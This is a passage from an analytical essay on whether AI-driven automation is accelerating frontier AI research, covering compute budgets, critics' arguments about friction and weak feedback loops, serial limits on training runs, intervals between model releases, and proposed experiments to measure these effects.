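According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), which summarises the post, Tadepalli divides METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for the extra compute. The post also quotes Anthropic staff who described trying many more ideas at once, and one who said that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks. Tadepalli concedes that the calculation assumes a constant price for extra compute, which is probably false, because Anthropic has to take chips from other uses or buy more. Outsiders don't know how much compute Anthropic added.

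If Tadepalli is right, the acceleration came partly from running more experiments side by side, which doesn't allow a longer chain of dependent ones.

### Friction and weak feedback

Some writers expect the acceleration to fade for other reasons. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from March 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. The essay describes three kinds of friction:

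- Agents are good at improving a single number, such as loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model.
- Extra agents add less and less, because similar models propose similar solutions and people have to supervise them. Lambert expects the intuition of the best few researchers, and the time to run experiments, to be the final bottleneck.
- People will still decide which projects get the chips, and they are unlikely to hand billions of dollars of compute to agents working alone.

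The experiments by Chen and colleagues support part of Lambert's argument. When an agent optimised for only one benchmark, its gains did not generalise. Agents also tended to converge on one approach. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own corrected answers. But the agents did improve three to five benchmarks at once while preserving other abilities, more than Lambert's first point would suggest. They also coordinated through the forum without a person assigning tasks, though five agents are far fewer than the thousands Lambert has in mind.

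Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a simple reading, each improvement in AI now leads to a further improvement only a tenth to a fifth as large. If that ratio stayed constant, all the further improvements together would add 11% to 25% to the original one. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate for a similar parameter is much higher, putting the loop slightly above the point where it sustains itself.

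Naam published in September 2026, about six weeks before METR's report, and gave the lack of runaway acceleration as one reason to doubt an explosion. The report weakens this reason, since progress at one leading company had sped up. Greenblatt, who takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, had expected AI to speed up progress that year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz. But a doubling of the pace of progress does not show that the loop can sustain itself. AI developers also kept adding chips, and a weak loop can still produce a large speed-up while resources keep growing. Naam also acknowledges that the article's own estimate could be wrong.

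### What a doubling implies about the serial floor

Anthropic's data fit models that make very different predictions. The table shows the predicted speed of research, relative to no AI help, if AI made everything except the experiments 12 or 120 times as fast and compute for experiments followed its usual trend.

| Model | Labour 12 times as fast | Labour 120 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and compute equally important | 3.5 | 11 |
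| Compute harder to replace (ρ = −0.2) | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Waiting fixed at 30% of the original cycle | 2.8 | 3.3 |

All three are close to the 2.5 to 3 that Cotra infers for progress in methods. But in the last row, Anthropic would already have most of the speed-up it could get without changing its experiments. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation, in which acceleration keeps compounding, leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation requires something like the first row to be true.

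Cotra's first step also changes the rough estimate of a 45% waiting share, which compared the staff's twelvefold gain with overall progress. Comparing that gain with the speed of research on methods is more appropriate and gives a share of 27% to 35%. This estimate is still weak because it relies on the same informal reports.

A serial floor on training the next model would instead show up as a limit on how often better models arrive. Suppose a company used to spend three months on research and then three months on training. To double its pace, it could produce a model every three months. That would leave no time for research if training still took three months, but two months if training took one. Alternatively, it could keep the six-month schedule and make each model twice as large an improvement, in which case the length of the training run wouldn't matter. A twofold speed-up therefore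 doesn't show whether the company is close to the floor.

#### Intervals between models

Leading companies now release models at short intervals. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, announced Mythos Preview in April, and had published a safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 by late September. Gaps of one or two months are shorter than the 90-day training runs of GPT-4 and Llama 3, and much shorter than the seven and a half months that Epoch AI's trend implies for training runs in late 2026.

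A two-month gap between releases doesn't show that pretraining runs have become that short. Several releases can share one pretrained model and differ only in later training, and the published reinforcement-learning runs of one to three weeks would fit into that gap. Companies can also overlap their runs, so the gap between releases can be shorter than a run.

The intervals are an upper limit on how long researchers wait for some kind of better model, and they suggest that this wait is now short. They are poor evidence of how long a pretraining discovery takes to reach researchers, which is the delay that matters in Ord's analysis. To estimate that delay, outsiders would need to know when each pretraining run began and which models came from it.

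### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that existing statistics aren't enough to determine how fast automated research would go. Existing estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of the level at which progress would accelerate, and they rely on poor proxies such as the number of published papers. The usual economic model puts no limit on parallel work, so it implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress almost immediately. In practice, they would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

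They proposed three kinds of experiment:

1. Vary the training data and the algorithms separately, to find out how much progress comes from each.
2. Give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover.
3. Test algorithms from small runs at larger sizes, to find out how often they still work.

Patel and Han did a small version of the first when they compared old and new training methods, and they found larger gains from data. Researchers have also done parts of the third, such as the comparison of ten optimizers, though only far below frontier scale. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier run, which few organisations have. No one appears to have published an attempt at the second with AI researchers.

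*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) is the closest study to a randomised test of how compute limits AI research, but it varied the AI model instead of the compute. In this pilot, participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. The task is relevant because shortening training runs is one of the main ways around the limit that sceptics say run duration places on AI research. However, the study compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. It also counted only active human time, which leaves out time spent waiting.

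Companies could also publish more of what they already measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, proposes regular figures on how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. The compute figures could help test Tadepalli's explanation. The length of training runs is not one of the three measures.

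Randomly assigning compute budgets would not isolate the effect of run length either, because a larger budget allows more experiments as well as faster ones. A company could measure that effect directly by giving two groups of automated researchers the same chips and the same problem, but delaying one group's results by a day after each run. If the delayed group made nearly as much progress as the other, waiting would matter much less than the sceptics think.
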